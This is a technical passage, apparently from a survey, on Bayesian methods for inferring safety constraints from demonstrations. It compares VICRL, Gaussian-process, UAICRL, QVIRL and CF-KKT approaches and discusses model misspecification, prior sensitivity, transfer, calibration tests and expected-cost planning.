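The likelihood is the maximum-entropy model again, with the product of the permissibilities along a trajectory in place of a strict yes or no. Its partition function sums over all trajectories, which is impossible here. VICRL estimates the sum's gradient from trajectories of a policy that it trains at the same time. Training alternates between two steps:

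1. A constrained reinforcement-learning algorithm improves the policy under the current cost.
2. The network raises the permissibility of what the expert did and lowers that of what the policy did, while the KL term holds it back.

If the policy takes the near bridge and the expert never does, the method lowers its estimate of how permissible the near bridge is. Training stops when the policy behaves like the expert. The method continually updates a single policy, whereas BICRL must compute a new plan for each proposal.

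### What independent distributions lose

VICRL sums the KL term over pairs. This sum equals the divergence between the full distributions only if the permissibilities are independent under both q and the prior. A draw for one state carries no information about the draw for its neighbour, even though the network gives similar Beta distributions to similar states.

Suppose such a model gave each hospital area its correct probability of being off limits (0.52, 0.44 and 0.04) but treated the three as independent. It would assign 26% to nothing being off limits and 23% to the laboratory and the ward both being off limits, although exactly one area is. The main corridor crosses both the laboratory and the ward, so its true risk is 0.96, but the independent model gives 0.73. When constraints are positively correlated, assuming independence overstates the risk instead. If five cells of a passage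 are either all closed, with probability 0.1, or all open, the risk of crossing them is 0.1, but the independent model gives 0.41.

Fitting by KL divergence can make this worse, because KL(q‖p) is infinite if q gives any probability to something p rules out. An independent distribution that leaves both the laboratory and the ward in doubt gives some probability to both bans at once, which the posterior rules out. The best independent approximation is therefore certain about the laboratory, and variational inference again produces a single estimate. In VICRL the permissibilities vary continuously, so the approximation need not collapse completely, but independent approximations fitted this way tend to be too narrow.

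The sum also covers only the pairs in the dataset. For other pairs, nothing pulls the network's output towards the prior, so its uncertainty there depends on how the network extrapolates.

### Results on the benchmark

Liu and colleagues built a benchmark of five simulated robots and a motorway driving task. The robots earn more reward beyond an invisible line they may not cross. The driving task replays 3,041 scenarios cut from recordings of German motorways, and the car must stay below 40 metres per second or keep 20 metres from other vehicles. The most informative comparison is with maximum entropy constraint learning (MECL), which uses the same model of the expert but returns a single constraint. Feasible reward is the reward the agent collects before its first violation.

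| Environment | Violation rate, MECL | Violation rate, VICRL | Feasible reward, MECL | Feasible reward, VICRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half-Cheetah | 40% | 0% | 3,025 | 3,806 |
| Ant | 0% | 2% | 8,546 | 13,670 |
| Pendulum | 73% | 39% | 1.02 | 6.64 |
| Walker | 19% | 7% | 127 | 93 |
| Swimmer | 88% | 59% | 64 | 191 |
| Motorway, speed limit | 31% | 24% | 0.97 | −0.90 |
| Motorway, distance | 41% | 31% | 2.15 | 4.60 |

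VICRL violated the constraint less often in six of the seven tasks, though a violation rate of 59% is still unsafe. Liu and colleagues attribute the improvement to the agent acting conservatively because it must satisfy all the sampled constraints. A single estimate with a large safety margin might also reduce violations, so it is unclear how much of the improvement comes from knowing where the uncertainty lies.

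Other tests on the benchmark also suggest excess caution. On 7-by-7 grids, where the true constraint is easy to draw, VICRL and the other methods usually marked too many cells as forbidden, even though the KL term is supposed to keep the constraint small. When some demonstrations violated the constraint, the single-estimate method MECL was the most robust.

### Reading a constraint off an optimal path

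Chou, Wang and Berenson (2021), in *Gaussian Process Constraint Learning for Scalable Chance-Constrained Motion Planning from Demonstrations*, make the stronger assumption that each demonstration is locally optimal, meaning that no small change to it would be both permitted and better. This assumption yields much more precise evidence. The constraint is a function g of position that is zero or negative where the robot may go and positive where it may not. The earlier method of Chou and colleagues also used local optimality, but it needed the constraint's form in advance, for example a union of boxes.

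Suppose a porter walks from (−2, 0) to (2, 0) in two steps and wants to minimise the sum of the squared step lengths. With no restrictions, the best midpoint is (0, 0), but the recorded midpoint is (0, 1), where the gradient of the cost is (0, 4). Moving the midpoint down would have reduced the cost at a rate of 4 per metre, so a locally optimal porter would have done so unless something was in the way.

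The Karush–Kuhn–Tucker (KKT) conditions, which hold at any well-behaved constrained optimum, make this exact. Leaving out the known constraints, they require

$$\nabla L+\eta\,\nabla g=0,\qquad \eta\ge 0,\qquad \eta\, g=0,$$

where L is the porter's cost and η is a multiplier that measures how hard the constraint pushes back. Since ∇L is not zero, η cannot be zero either, and the last condition then forces g = 0. The midpoint lies exactly on the boundary. The first condition gives ∇g = (0, −4/η), so the forbidden region lies directly below. The value of η remains unknown, and the method sets it to 1. This affects how steeply g rises but not the direction in which the boundary faces.

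Real robots also obey known constraints, such as a limit on how sharply a car can turn. A small linear program therefore checks, for every recorded time step, whether the known constraints alone can explain the position. If they can't, the unknown constraint must be active there. In the car experiment, the test correctly found no contact on a path that curved only because of the car's dynamics. However, the test can miss real contact. For example, a straight path along a flat wall touches the wall but looks the same as it would without one, because crossing the wall would gain nothing. At such points, the method establishes only that g is not positive.

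When known and unknown constraints restrict the robot at the same time, several gradient directions may fit. The method uses two further checks to detect these points and discards them, partly because a Gaussian distribution describes this ambiguity poorly. The posterior therefore omits the uncertainty about those directions.

### Filling in the rest with a Gaussian process

The boundary points say nothing by themselves about the space between them. A Gaussian process fills it in. It is a probability distribution over functions in which the values at any finite set of points have a joint Gaussian distribution. A kernel k(x, x′) sets how strongly the values at two points vary together, usually more strongly the closer they are. With a prior mean of zero, observed values Y at points X and noise variance σ², the posterior mean and variance at a new point z are

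$$\mu(z)=k(z,X)\big[k(X,X)+\sigma^2 I\big]^{-1}Y,$$
$$\mathrm{var}(z)=k(z,z)-k(z,X)\big[k(X,X)+\sigma^2 I\big]^{-1}k(X,z).$$

Y doesn't appear in the second formula, so for a fixed kernel the variance depends only on where the data lie, and it grows with distance from them. The derivative of a Gaussian process is also a Gaussian process, so the model can use the gradients from the KKT conditions as well as the zeros.

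One contact point in one dimension is enough to see the behaviour. Suppose the prior variance is 1, the kernel is exp(−(x − x′)²/2) with distances in metres, and the data say that g is 0 at the contact point and falls at a rate of 1 per metre away from the obstacle. The probability that g is zero or negative, so that the robot may be there, is then:

| Distance from the contact point | On the free side | On the obstacle's side |
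|---|---|---|
| 0.5 m | 0.997 | 0.003 |
| 1 m | 0.88 | 0.12 |
| 2 m | 0.61 | 0.39 |
| 3 m | 0.51 | 0.49 |

Three metres away, the contact barely shifts the estimate in either direction. The posterior therefore stays uncertain on open floor far from any demonstration and inside large obstacles. Chou and colleagues saw both effects, and their learned obstacles were hollow because no demonstrator can collect data inside an obstacle.

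They tested five constraints and counted the states that the model misclassified as safe or unsafe, first using the posterior mean of g and then adding a buffer that accepts a state only if the mean plus two standard deviations is at most zero.

| Constraint | Demonstrations | Wrongly safe, mean | Wrongly unsafe, mean | Wrongly safe, buffer | Wrongly unsafe, buffer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wall of a cup | 4 | 0.004% | 0.02% | 0.000% | 3.5% |
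| Height limit for a car on hills | 9 | 1.7% | 0.4% | 0.07% | 64.8% |
| Two boxes, for a drone | 24 | 3.2% | 1.6% | 0.19% | 86.6% |
| Tree, for a drone | 25 | 0.6% | 0.7% | 0.004% | 31.4% |
| Obstacle for a robot arm | 50 | 1.4% | 0.7% | 0.01% | 70.6% |

The mean is accurate given how few demonstrations it uses. An older method that builds constraints from boxes wrongly classified 14.9% of states as safe in the tree task, though it learned the two boxes perfectly when it was given the number of boxes. The buffer removes nearly all the remaining dangerous errors, but in four of the five tasks it does so by marking large parts of the free space as unsafe. More contact points would shrink those parts, and Chou and colleagues acknowledge that the method needs dense coverage.

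The model leaves out some uncertainty. Training picks one best setting for the kernel, including the distance over which g varies, and treats it as certain. It also adds a penalty that pushes the model towards classifying the demonstrations as safe, so the result isn't purely a Bayesian posterior. Most seriously, the model doesn't allow for mistakes by the expert. If a porter wandered slightly off the best line for no reason, this would produce a contact point where there is no obstacle, and the model would treat that point as certain.

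In return, the model keeps the correlations that VICRL drops. In the one-dimensional example, the values of g at 2 and 3 metres on the free side have a correlation of 0.63. A planner can therefore compute the probability that a whole path is permitted, not just a separate probability for each point. In *Active Constraint Learning in High Dimensions from Demonstrations*, Qiu, Chiu and Chou (2025) sample complete constraint functions from such a posterior.

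### Sampling the network's weights

A neural network can represent constraints that are neither smooth nor low-dimensional. If we are uncertain about its weights, each sample of the weights gives a complete constraint. The exact posterior over thousands of weights is too hard to compute, and a common substitute is dropout, which switches off randomly chosen units of the network. Engineers ordinarily use dropout only during training, but Monte Carlo dropout, which *Safety Enhancement for Deep Reinforcement Learning in Autonomous Separation Assurance* (2021) describes, also uses it during prediction. The spread of the predictions over several runs on the same input measures the uncertainty. In theory this amounts to variational inference, with the randomly thinned networks as the family q.

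Xu and Liu (2024), in *Uncertainty-aware Constraint Inference in Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, apply this to constraints in a method called UAICRL. Their network outputs the probability that an action is permissible, and they measure epistemic uncertainty about a trajectory τ by mutual information:

$$I(\omega;\Phi\mid\tau,D)\approx H\Big[\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}p(\Phi\mid\tau;\omega_m)\Big]-\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}H\big[p(\Phi\mid\tau;\omega_m)\big].$$

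Here Φ indicates whether the trajectory is permissible, ω_m is the m-th sample of the weights, and H is the entropy, which for a yes-or-no question is largest at a probability of 0.5. The first term is the uncertainty of the averaged prediction, and the second is the average uncertainty of the individual networks' predictions.

This difference measures how much the sampled networks disagree. If two networks give a probability of 0.9 and two give 0.1, the average is 0.5, which has an entropy of 1 bit. Each network's own prediction has an entropy of 0.47 bits, so the mutual information is 1 − 0.47 = 0.53 bits. If all four networks give 0.5, the average is the same, but the mutual information is zero because each prediction also has an entropy of 1 bit.

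UAICRL subtracts the mutual information from its training objective. Xu and Liu treat the first term of the mutual information as independent of the weights and argue that it falls to zero once the dataset contains the trajectory and its label, so they generate extra trajectories and add them to the dataset. The second term stays in the objective with a plus sign, which pushes the individual networks toward less certain predictions on unfamiliar trajectories.

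The generator models trajectories as fluid running through pipes. It learns a flow for each state-action pair such that the flow into each state equals the flow out, with a reward of 1 where a recorded trajectory ends. Choosing actions in proportion to their flow produces new trajectories that resemble the recorded ones. UAICRL trains one generator on the expert's trajectories and another on the current policy's, then labels the first generator's output permissible and the second's impermissible.

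The reasoning behind this is somewhat doubtful. Epistemic uncertainty should fall because of new information about the constraint, but the generated trajectories contain no new observations of the expert, and their labels come from the generator that produced them. If the expert's generator produces a trajectory through a forbidden cell, the network learns that the cell is allowed. Training the networks to disagree less also lowers the measured uncertainty whether or not they have become more accurate. The generated data can still act as a sensible smoothing assumption that routes similar to an expert's are probably allowed. On a grid, using it removed some of the superfluous constraints that an earlier method had inferred.

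The results are good in most tasks. Xu and Liu ran the five robots from the VICRL benchmark with random noise added to their movements:

| Environment | Violation rate, VICRL | Violation rate, UAICRL | Feasible reward, VICRL | Feasible reward, UAICRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half-Cheetah | 57% | 7% | 615 | 1,714 |
| Ant | 37% | 42% | 642 | 1,314 |
| Walker | 0% | 0% | 92 | 400 |
| Swimmer | 88% | 86% | 106 | 177 |
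| Pendulum | 91% | 52% | 0.14 | 0.26 |

UAICRL earned more reward in all five tasks but made a large difference to safety in only two. The comparison doesn't separate UAICRL's two improvements, which are generating data and planning against the worst outcomes of the noise. A variant that generated data but didn't plan this way still beat the older methods in most environments, so the data probably help. On three noisy 7-by-7 grids, with a 1% chance of a random move at each step, the full UAICRL method broke the constraint in 13%, 9% and 34% of runs, compared with 35%, 33% and 45% for VICRL.

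### Uncertainty about the value of actions

*Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Bajgar, Tisnikar and colleagues, 2026) introduced QVIRL, a method for inferring rewards that keeps the correlations and scales to images. It fits a joint Gaussian distribution over Q*(s, a), the value of taking action a in state s and acting optimally afterwards. A network outputs a mean, a standard deviation and an embedding (a short list of numbers) for each state–action pair, and a kernel on the embeddings sets the correlations. The correlations matter because an expert's choice is evidence only about differences between action values. Adding 10 to every value in a state would not change the expert's behaviour.

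The reward then follows from the values in one step:

$$R(s,a)=Q^*(s,a)-\gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{s'}\Big[\max_{a'}Q^*(s',a')\Big].$$

The maximum of several Gaussian variables is not Gaussian, so QVIRL replaces it with a Gaussian of approximately the right mean and variance. This makes the reward Gaussian too, so its KL divergence from a Gaussian prior has a closed form, and training does not require repeated planning.

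Bajgar and colleagues compared QVIRL's results with long MCMC runs on 100 random 8-by-8 grids. QVIRL's 90% intervals contained the true reward in 90% of states, compared with 52% for AVRIL, an earlier variational method that keeps only a single estimate of the action values. QVIRL also learned to play two Atari games from raw pixels about as well as a strong method that doesn't estimate uncertainty.

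It does not yet infer constraints. The obvious way to do so is to infer the total reward and subtract the known nominal reward, leaving the penalty. In the three-route example, route A was forbidden with probability 0.105, so its penalty is 6 with that probability and 0 otherwise. This distribution has a mean of 0.63 and a standard deviation of 1.84. A Gaussian with the same mean and standard deviation gives a 37% chance that the penalty is negative, which would make it a bonus, and a chance of less than 1% that it exceeds 5, compared with 10.5% under the original distribution.

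A version for constraints would need a prior that puts most of its weight on a penalty of exactly zero and allows no bonuses. The posterior would need a similar shape, so the Gaussian formulas for the KL term would no longer apply. Strict bans would have to be approximated by a large finite penalty, since a Gaussian cannot represent an action worth minus infinity.

QVIRL also works best with extra transitions from states the expert did not visit, because training shapes the posterior only where there are data. When the goal is to learn constraints, those states include the forbidden ones. Collecting the extra transitions with a real robot could be dangerous, for example in a hospital ward, so they would have to come from a simulator or a known model of the environment.

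### Cost, assumptions and joint samples

Many decisions depend on combinations of bans, so it matters whether a method can sample a whole constraint with all its parts consistent. The times below come from different hardware, so they are only a rough guide.

| Method | Main computation | Main assumptions | Joint samples of a whole constraint? |
|---|---|---|---|
| BICRL (MCMC) | A new plan for every proposal | Few, discrete states; noisy expert | Yes |
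| VICRL | A policy and a network, trained in turn; 2–4 hours per robot run | Noisy expert; independent permissibilities | No |
| Gaussian process | Fast linear programs, then a fit whose cost grows with the cube of the number of data values | Locally optimal expert; smooth constraint; few dimensions | Yes |
| UAICRL | As VICRL, plus two trajectory generators; 2–4 hours per robot run | Dropout approximates the posterior; generated labels are right | Yes, one per set of dropped units |
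| QVIRL | One network, without repeated planning | Gaussian action values; extra transitions | Only of rewards |

The Gaussian process best suits a physical obstacle and a careful demonstrator, such as a skilled operator steering a robot arm. A neural network is more realistic for driving, because human drivers are far from locally optimal and a car's situation has too many dimensions to cover with contact points. Of the two network methods for constraints, only UAICRL gives joint samples, and their spread depends partly on a dropout rate that the designer chooses.

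The published tests do not show which of these posteriors is the most accurate. VICRL and UAICRL report how often a policy broke the constraint, but a more cautious policy can lower that rate without a more accurate posterior. The Gaussian-process experiments mainly count errors on a map. On a small grid, each constraint posterior could be compared directly with a reference posterior from MCMC, a test that QVIRL has passed for rewards.

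## When the posterior is wrong

A robot can compute its posterior exactly and still be badly wrong. Bayes' rule takes as given the list of hypotheses, the model of the expert, the reward, the dynamics (how actions change the state) and the prior. An error in any of them carries over into the posterior, often without widening it. Collecting more data of the same kind may only make the robot more confident in the wrong answer.

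### The true rule is not on the list

Suppose the hospital has no restricted area. The porters avoid the main corridor because their carts are not allowed through a doorway on it, between the laboratory and the ward. The robot still considers only the hypotheses that the laboratory, the ward or the atrium is restricted.

With the doorway closed, a porter takes the garden path with probability 0.924 and the back corridor with probability 0.076, just as if the ward were off limits. The first trip along the back corridor, which crosses the laboratory, rules out a laboratory ban. Every trip multiplies the odds of a ward ban over an atrium ban by 3.5. After ten trips, one of them along the back corridor, those odds are about 285,000 to 1, even though the ward is open.

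In general, as data accumulate, the posterior concentrates on whichever hypothesis predicts behaviour closest, in KL divergence, to the expert's real behaviour. Here the divergence is zero, so no check on this trip could expose the mistake, but a different trip could. If a porter's best route crosses the ward but not the doorway, the porter will walk through the ward, which is impossible under the robot's hypothesis.

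The best remedy is therefore to test the posterior's predictions on trips that differ from those used to compute it. Reserving some probability for "none of these" also helps, because surprising data then prompt the designer to add new hypotheses.

### How skilled is the expert?

The three-route example assumed that β, the expert's skill, was 0.5. Routes A, B and C earn 10, 8 and 5, and A and B are each forbidden with prior probability 0.2. Other values of β change the probability that A is forbidden considerably:

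| Assumed β | After one trip on A and one on B | After two trips on B |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.17 | 0.28 |
| 0.5 | 0.105 | 0.68 |
| 2 | 0.006 | 0.999 |

The posterior stays near the prior when β is low, because most choices are then modeled as chance. A high β means modeling every choice as deliberate, so two trips are enough for near certainty in either direction.

More trips do not necessarily help. Suppose that only B is forbidden, the expert's real β is 0.5, and in 100 trips the expert takes A 91 times, C 7 times, and B twice by mistake. A robot that assumes β = 0.5 becomes virtually certain that B is forbidden, but one that assumes β = 2 becomes virtually certain that nothing is. An expert with β = 2 would enter a forbidden B only once in about nine million trips, so the second robot concludes from the two mistakes that B is allowed.

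The trips on C reveal the error. An expert with β = 2 would choose C about once in 22,000 trips, but this one chose it seven times in 100. If the robot starts with equal probabilities for β = 0.5 and β = 2 and infers β together with the bans, these trips favour 0.5 by more than 10¹⁸ to 1, and the robot reaches the right answer.

Two trips are too few for this, so it is better to estimate β from choices where no constraint is in doubt. For example, if two permitted routes differ by 2 points and the expert picks the better one on 73% of trips, β is 0.5.

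Methods that infer rewards are less sensitive to β. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2022) proves that with unlimited data, a maximum-entropy learner with the wrong β still recovers a reward that ranks all policies correctly. This guarantee does not extend to constraints. Suppose nothing is forbidden in the three-route example and the learner assumes β = 2 instead of the true value of 0.5. Rewards of 6.25, 5.75 and 5 then fit the behaviour perfectly and rank the routes correctly. But if the learner knows that the nominal rewards are 10, 8 and 5 and may give each route its own penalty, it infers penalties of 3.75 on A and 2.25 on B.

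Real people also differ from the model in ways no value of β can capture. The same theorem shows that any other error in the maximum-entropy model can change the ranking of policies. In a related model, Boltzmann rationality, an action's probability grows exponentially with its optimal value. Inference with this model still finds the right optimal policies as long as the real expert takes every action sometimes and the best one most often. A model that assumes a perfect expert is not robust to any error.

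### When the expert slips

Suppose that A is the forbidden route, and the expert takes B nine times and A once by mistake. If the model treats the constraint as a strict ban, that one mistake reduces the probability of the true hypothesis to zero, and no number of later trips on B can raise it. If the model instead uses a penalty of 6 with β = 0.5, the same ten trips give a probability of 0.998 that A is forbidden. A strict model can also eliminate every hypothesis, in which case Bayes' rule requires dividing by zero.

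Some evidence suggests that methods with soft penalties can cope with an expert who often breaks the constraint. In *Simplifying Constraint Inference with Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Hugessen, Wiltzer and Berseth trained a simulated running robot on datasets in which 20%, 50% or 80% of the expert's trajectories broke the constraint at least once. Their method and the older MECL both kept the violation rate near zero in all three cases. Both methods return a single constraint, though, so the experiment doesn't show whether a posterior would still have the right width.

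### Wrong rewards and wrong dynamics

In the hospital example, β was 1, and the robot assumed that the main corridor was worth 10 to a porter, the garden path 9 and the back corridor 6.5. Suppose the main corridor is crowded and porters value it at only 8. Even with no ban on that corridor, they would take the garden path on 69% of trips, compared with 26% under the robot's assumptions. Two trips along the garden path are therefore weaker evidence against an atrium ban than the robot calculates. The probability of a ban is 0.20 instead of 0.04, so the robot's route through the atrium is five times as risky as it estimates.

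Errors in the dynamics matter for the same reason, since they change what the expert could have gained by acting differently. Skalse and Abate prove that a reward learner with the wrong transition probabilities or discount factor is no longer guaranteed to find the right optimal policies, under nearly any natural model of the expert. However, they require the learned reward to have exactly the same optimal policies as the true one. They expect a small error to have a small effect, but leave that analysis to later work.

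Zhang and colleagues provide part of that analysis for constraints. Their method, counterfactual KKT (CF-KKT), doesn't need to know the dynamics or to see unsafe behaviour. It works as follows:

1. A neural network learns to predict the next state from the expert's recorded transitions.
2. The method randomly changes the expert's actions over 24 steps and predicts the results. It keeps alternatives that should earn more than the expert's own actions, including an estimate of later rewards.
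3. A second network learns a constraint that these alternatives violate on average. The KKT conditions provide further evidence from the expert's own path.

Across five simulated robot tasks, 92% to 100% of the alternatives that the method kept actually broke the constraint, even with learned dynamics. The method needs both the alternatives and the KKT conditions. With the alternatives alone, the network rejected every transition in a separate test dataset, and with the KKT conditions alone, it was too permissive in four of the five tasks.

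The sensitivity result covers a simpler version of the method, in which the constraint has a known form with an unknown parameter θ, such as the position of a line. Let ψ be the weights of the dynamics model and ψ̂ their fitted values. Let z collect θ and the multipliers, and let F(z, ψ) = 0 be the optimality conditions of the fitting problem. Then

$$\|z^*(\psi)-z^*(\hat\psi)\|\le\big\|(\nabla_z F)^{-1}\nabla_\psi F\big\|\,\|\psi-\hat\psi\|+O\big(\|\psi-\hat\psi\|^2\big).$$

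A small error in the dynamics thus causes at most a roughly proportional error in the constraint. The constant of proportionality is large when ∇_z F is nearly singular, which happens when quite different constraints fit the demonstrations almost equally well. The result holds only near the fitted solution, and only if every inequality is clearly active or clearly inactive there. It doesn't specify how small the dynamics error must be.

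In practice the simpler version was usually accurate. From one trajectory per task, it placed the line for HalfCheetah at −2.98, close to the true position of −3. For BlockedAnt it gave −2.05 instead of −3, which forbids 0.95 units of permitted space. The BlockedAnt demonstrations also fitted the optimality conditions less well, so a poor fit can be a sign that the line is misplaced.

Zhang and colleagues also replaced the known reward with a learned one. The table gives the average number of steps that broke the constraint in a 1,000-step episode:

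| Task | Known reward | Reward learned from values | Reward learned from values and gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ant, speed limit | 2.8 | 7.1 | 2.3 |
| BlockedAnt | 15.3 | 89.4 | 67.0 |
| BlockedHopper | 17.6 | 65.1 | 37.3 |
| HalfCheetah | 54.3 | 133.5 | 51.1 |
| Walker, speed limit | 74.3 | 138.0 | 100.2 |

The KKT conditions rely on the reward's gradients, and a learned reward can predict values well but still have the wrong gradients. Training on gradients helped in every task, but those gradients came from the true reward, which would not be available if the reward were really unknown.

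CF-KKT returns a single constraint, and Zhang and colleagues leave uncertainty about rewards and dynamics to future work. A Bayesian method can address this uncertainty directly by treating rewards and dynamics as unknowns and sampling them along with the constraint.

When the reward is completely unknown, *Learning Safety Constraints from Demonstrations with Unknown Rewards* (2023) offers a more cautious method, Convex Constraint Learning for Reinforcement Learning (CoCoRL). It relies on the fact that expected costs are averages, so if two experts each stay within the budget, an agent that imitates each of them half the time does too. CoCoRL provably guarantees safety, which inferring a reward cannot do.

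### What the prior decides

If no sensible route passes a storeroom, the probability that it is off limits stays at its prior value, even after a thousand trips.

These leftover probabilities accumulate along a route. Suppose a robot's new route crosses ten cells about which it has no evidence. If a sparse prior gives each cell an independent 1% chance of being forbidden, the whole route is permitted with probability 0.90. If the prior gives each cell a 50% chance instead, that probability is 0.001. A robot with the sparse prior takes the route, while a robot with the 50% prior refuses it, even though both have seen the same data.

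A sparse prior suits environments where constraints are rare, and it guards against false ones, such as the harmless tiles marked as forbidden when Shah and colleagues extended Scobee and Sastry's greedy search. However, it treats unfamiliar places as safe. A cautious prior treats them as unsafe, and at the extreme it forbids everything the expert did not do. In *Understanding Constraint Inference in Safety-Critical Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Yue, Wang and colleagues (2025) call this solution trivial because it keeps the agent safe but gives up reward.

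Restricting the hypotheses can also remove other errors. In Skalse and Abate's example, the reward is earned on only one transition, so a wrong discount factor no longer affects which policies are optimal. But a narrower set of hypotheses is more likely to exclude the true one.

A designer can check how much the posterior depends on the prior by repeating the calculation with a sparse prior and a cautious one. In the hospital, two trips along the garden path would leave the planners at even odds on an atrium ban only if they had started out 93% sure of it. The evidence about the atrium is therefore fairly strong, provided the reward is right. For the storeroom, each calculation would return the prior it started with, so only new evidence could show whether the storeroom is banned.

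### Carrying a constraint to a new task

A constraint that explains behaviour in one environment may fail in another. Yue and colleagues compare storing what the agent has learned as a cost function with storing it as a correction to the reward. For hard constraints, they prove that the inferred cost function prevents the agent from taking any forbidden action that would be profitable in both the old and the new environment. A reward correction doesn't guarantee this, because larger rewards can outweigh it.

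This was tested on four grid worlds, with the chance of a random move doubled from 5% to 10% and the reward at the goal raised from 1 to between 2 and 15. Agents with the reward correction entered forbidden cells, while those with the cost function learned to avoid them. According to the paper's bounds, the cost function needs 1/(1 − γ)² times as much data, which is 100 times as much for a discount factor γ of 0.9.

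The word "profitable" limits the guarantee. A porter on the observed trip has nothing to gain by entering the atrium, so the guarantee would not cover an atrium ban.

Hugessen and colleagues prove that inferring a constraint reduces to ordinary reward inference if the learner may multiply any cost function by any non-negative number, and they argue that nothing is lost in transfer. This is compatible with the failures that Yue and colleagues describe, which occur when the penalty keeps its old weight in the new environment. Hugessen and colleagues would turn the learned penalty back into a constraint and choose a new weight that enforces it. A robot using BICRL should likewise carry over the posterior on which states are forbidden and plan with strict bans, instead of reusing the penalty λ.

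Soft constraints are harder to transfer, and Yue and colleagues note that their safety guarantee no longer holds for them. An example from *Identifiability and Generalizability in Constrained Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2023) helps explain why. They study the reverse problem, where the constraints are known and the reward is unknown. An expert with β = 1 chooses between two actions worth 0 and 2, but may take the better one at most 75% of the time. Without the cap it would take that action 88% of the time, so with the cap it takes it exactly 75% of the time. It would do the same if the action were worth 20, so an observer cannot recover the reward.

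The same ambiguity arises when the reward is known and the constraint is not. An expert who has no cap but receives a penalty of 0.9 for the better action would also choose it 75% of the time, so no amount of data from this first task can distinguish that expert from the capped one. If the reward for that action rises from 2 to 4, the capped expert still chooses it 75% of the time, while the penalized expert chooses it 96% of the time.

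Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour prove that a learned reward works for all constraint budgets and all small changes in the dynamics only if the learner has identified it up to a constant. If any reward function is possible and there is more than one state, a single expert never provides enough information to do this. A single expert can be enough if a few features describe the reward. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour give a condition on these features that a designer can check in advance when the dynamics are known. This suggests describing constraints by features too, such as "wards" instead of particular cells, though the theorem covers only rewards.

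Even a hard constraint can depend on the dynamics. *Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube* (2025) shows that constraint learning tends to recover the states from which failure is unavoidable, not just the failures. A car at 10 metres per second that can brake at 5 metres per second squared needs 10 metres to stop. Its expert driver never gets within 10 metres of a wall at that speed, so the learner marks those states as forbidden. On ice, where it brakes half as hard, the car needs 20 metres, so the learned constraint is unsafe.

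The paper proposes learning a constraint under each of several dynamics and keeping only the states that all the learned constraints forbid. This would bring the constraint closer to the wall itself, and the planner would then have to compute each car's stopping distance.

### Testing calibration

A posterior is calibrated if its stated probabilities match observed frequencies. We can test this with simulated experts whose constraints we know:

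1. Draw a constraint from the prior and simulate an expert who follows it.
2. Compute the posterior from the expert's trips, without using the true constraint.
3. Build the 90% credible set, adding hypotheses from the most probable down, and record whether it contains the truth.
4. Repeat this several hundred times and count the successes.

If the simulated experts follow the robot's own model, an exact posterior must succeed at least 90% of the time on average. A rate lower than sampling error can explain points to a fault in the computation, such as a chain that mixes slowly or an approximation that omits correlations. With 200 runs, the standard error is about 2 percentage points. To test the model's assumptions as well, we have to simulate experts who don't follow it.

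The three-route example is small enough to calculate success rates exactly. When the true β is 0.5 and each expert makes two trips, a robot that assumes the correct β succeeds 97% of the time, while one that assumes β = 2 succeeds only 82% of the time. The first rate exceeds the 90% target because adding a whole hypothesis usually overshoots it.

With 100 trips per expert, the rate at which the second robot's credible set contains the truth rises to 87% on average, but it is only 19% when B alone is forbidden. The average looks almost acceptable because the set nearly always contains the truth in the other cases. A useful test therefore reports the rate separately for each kind of constraint, especially those that are dangerous to miss.

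Bajgar and colleagues ran a coverage test on QVIRL, which infers rewards rather than constraints. PBICRL, the method of Papadimitriou and Brown, returns only the most probable constraint, so there is no credible set to test. The same is true of CF-KKT. Zhang and colleagues use the word "calibration", but they mean that the learned constraint should accept about the same share of recorded transitions as the true one.

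Simulated experts can reveal only the errors that someone thought to simulate. A hospital could also test the robot's inferences on real porters' trips, using rules the hospital already knows. It would withhold each rule from the robot, let the robot infer it from the trips, and count how often the credible set contained the rule.

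## Acting on expected cost

A robot with a well-calibrated posterior still needs a rule for choosing a route. The simplest is to weight the cost of a plan under each hypothesis by the probability of that hypothesis, add up the results, and choose the plan with the lowest total. A policy chosen this way is an expected-cost policy.

### Two forms of the rule

Write c_C for the cost function of hypothesis C. For a hard ban, it is 1 when the agent enters a forbidden state and 0 otherwise. The expected cost of a policy π, averaged over the posterior, is

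$$\bar J(\pi)=\sum_{C}P(C\mid D)\;\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_{t}\gamma^{t}c_C(s_t,a_t)\Big].$$

One form of the rule subtracts a multiple of this cost from the reward, and the other puts a limit on it:

$$\max_{\pi}\;\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_t\gamma^t r(s_t,a_t)\Big]-\kappa\,\bar J(\pi)\qquad\text{or}\qquad \max_{\pi}\;\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_t\gamma^t r(s_t,a_t)\Big]\ \text{ subject to }\ \bar J(\pi)\le\varepsilon .$$

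The penalty κ is how bad the designer judges one violation to be, in units of reward. It need not equal BICRL's λ, which is part of the model of the expert.

The budget ε usually has to be above zero, even for a hard ban. A budget of zero allows only policies that satisfy every hypothesis with nonzero posterior probability, and in an unfamiliar building there may be no such policy.

### Why one average cost is enough

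The formula for the expected cost seems to require evaluating a policy under every hypothesis. But if the policy and the dynamics don't depend on which hypothesis is true, each trajectory has the same probability under all of them. The two averages can then change places:

$$\bar J(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_t\gamma^t\,\bar c(s_t,a_t)\Big],\qquad \bar c(s,a)=\sum_C P(C\mid D)\,c_C(s,a).$$

The expected cost of π under the posterior is its cost in a single CMDP whose cost function is the posterior mean, c̄. With 1,000 posterior samples, the robot averages them once and solves one planning problem instead of 1,000. In the penalty form, it can use any ordinary reinforcement-learning algorithm with r − κc̄ as the reward.

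In *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Ramachandran and Amir proved the same result for unknown rewards. A fixed policy's value is the sum of state rewards, each weighted by the discounted number of visits to that state, so the policy's average value equals its value under the average reward. In *Supervised Reward Inference*, Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues (2025) extended the proof to continuous states and actions.

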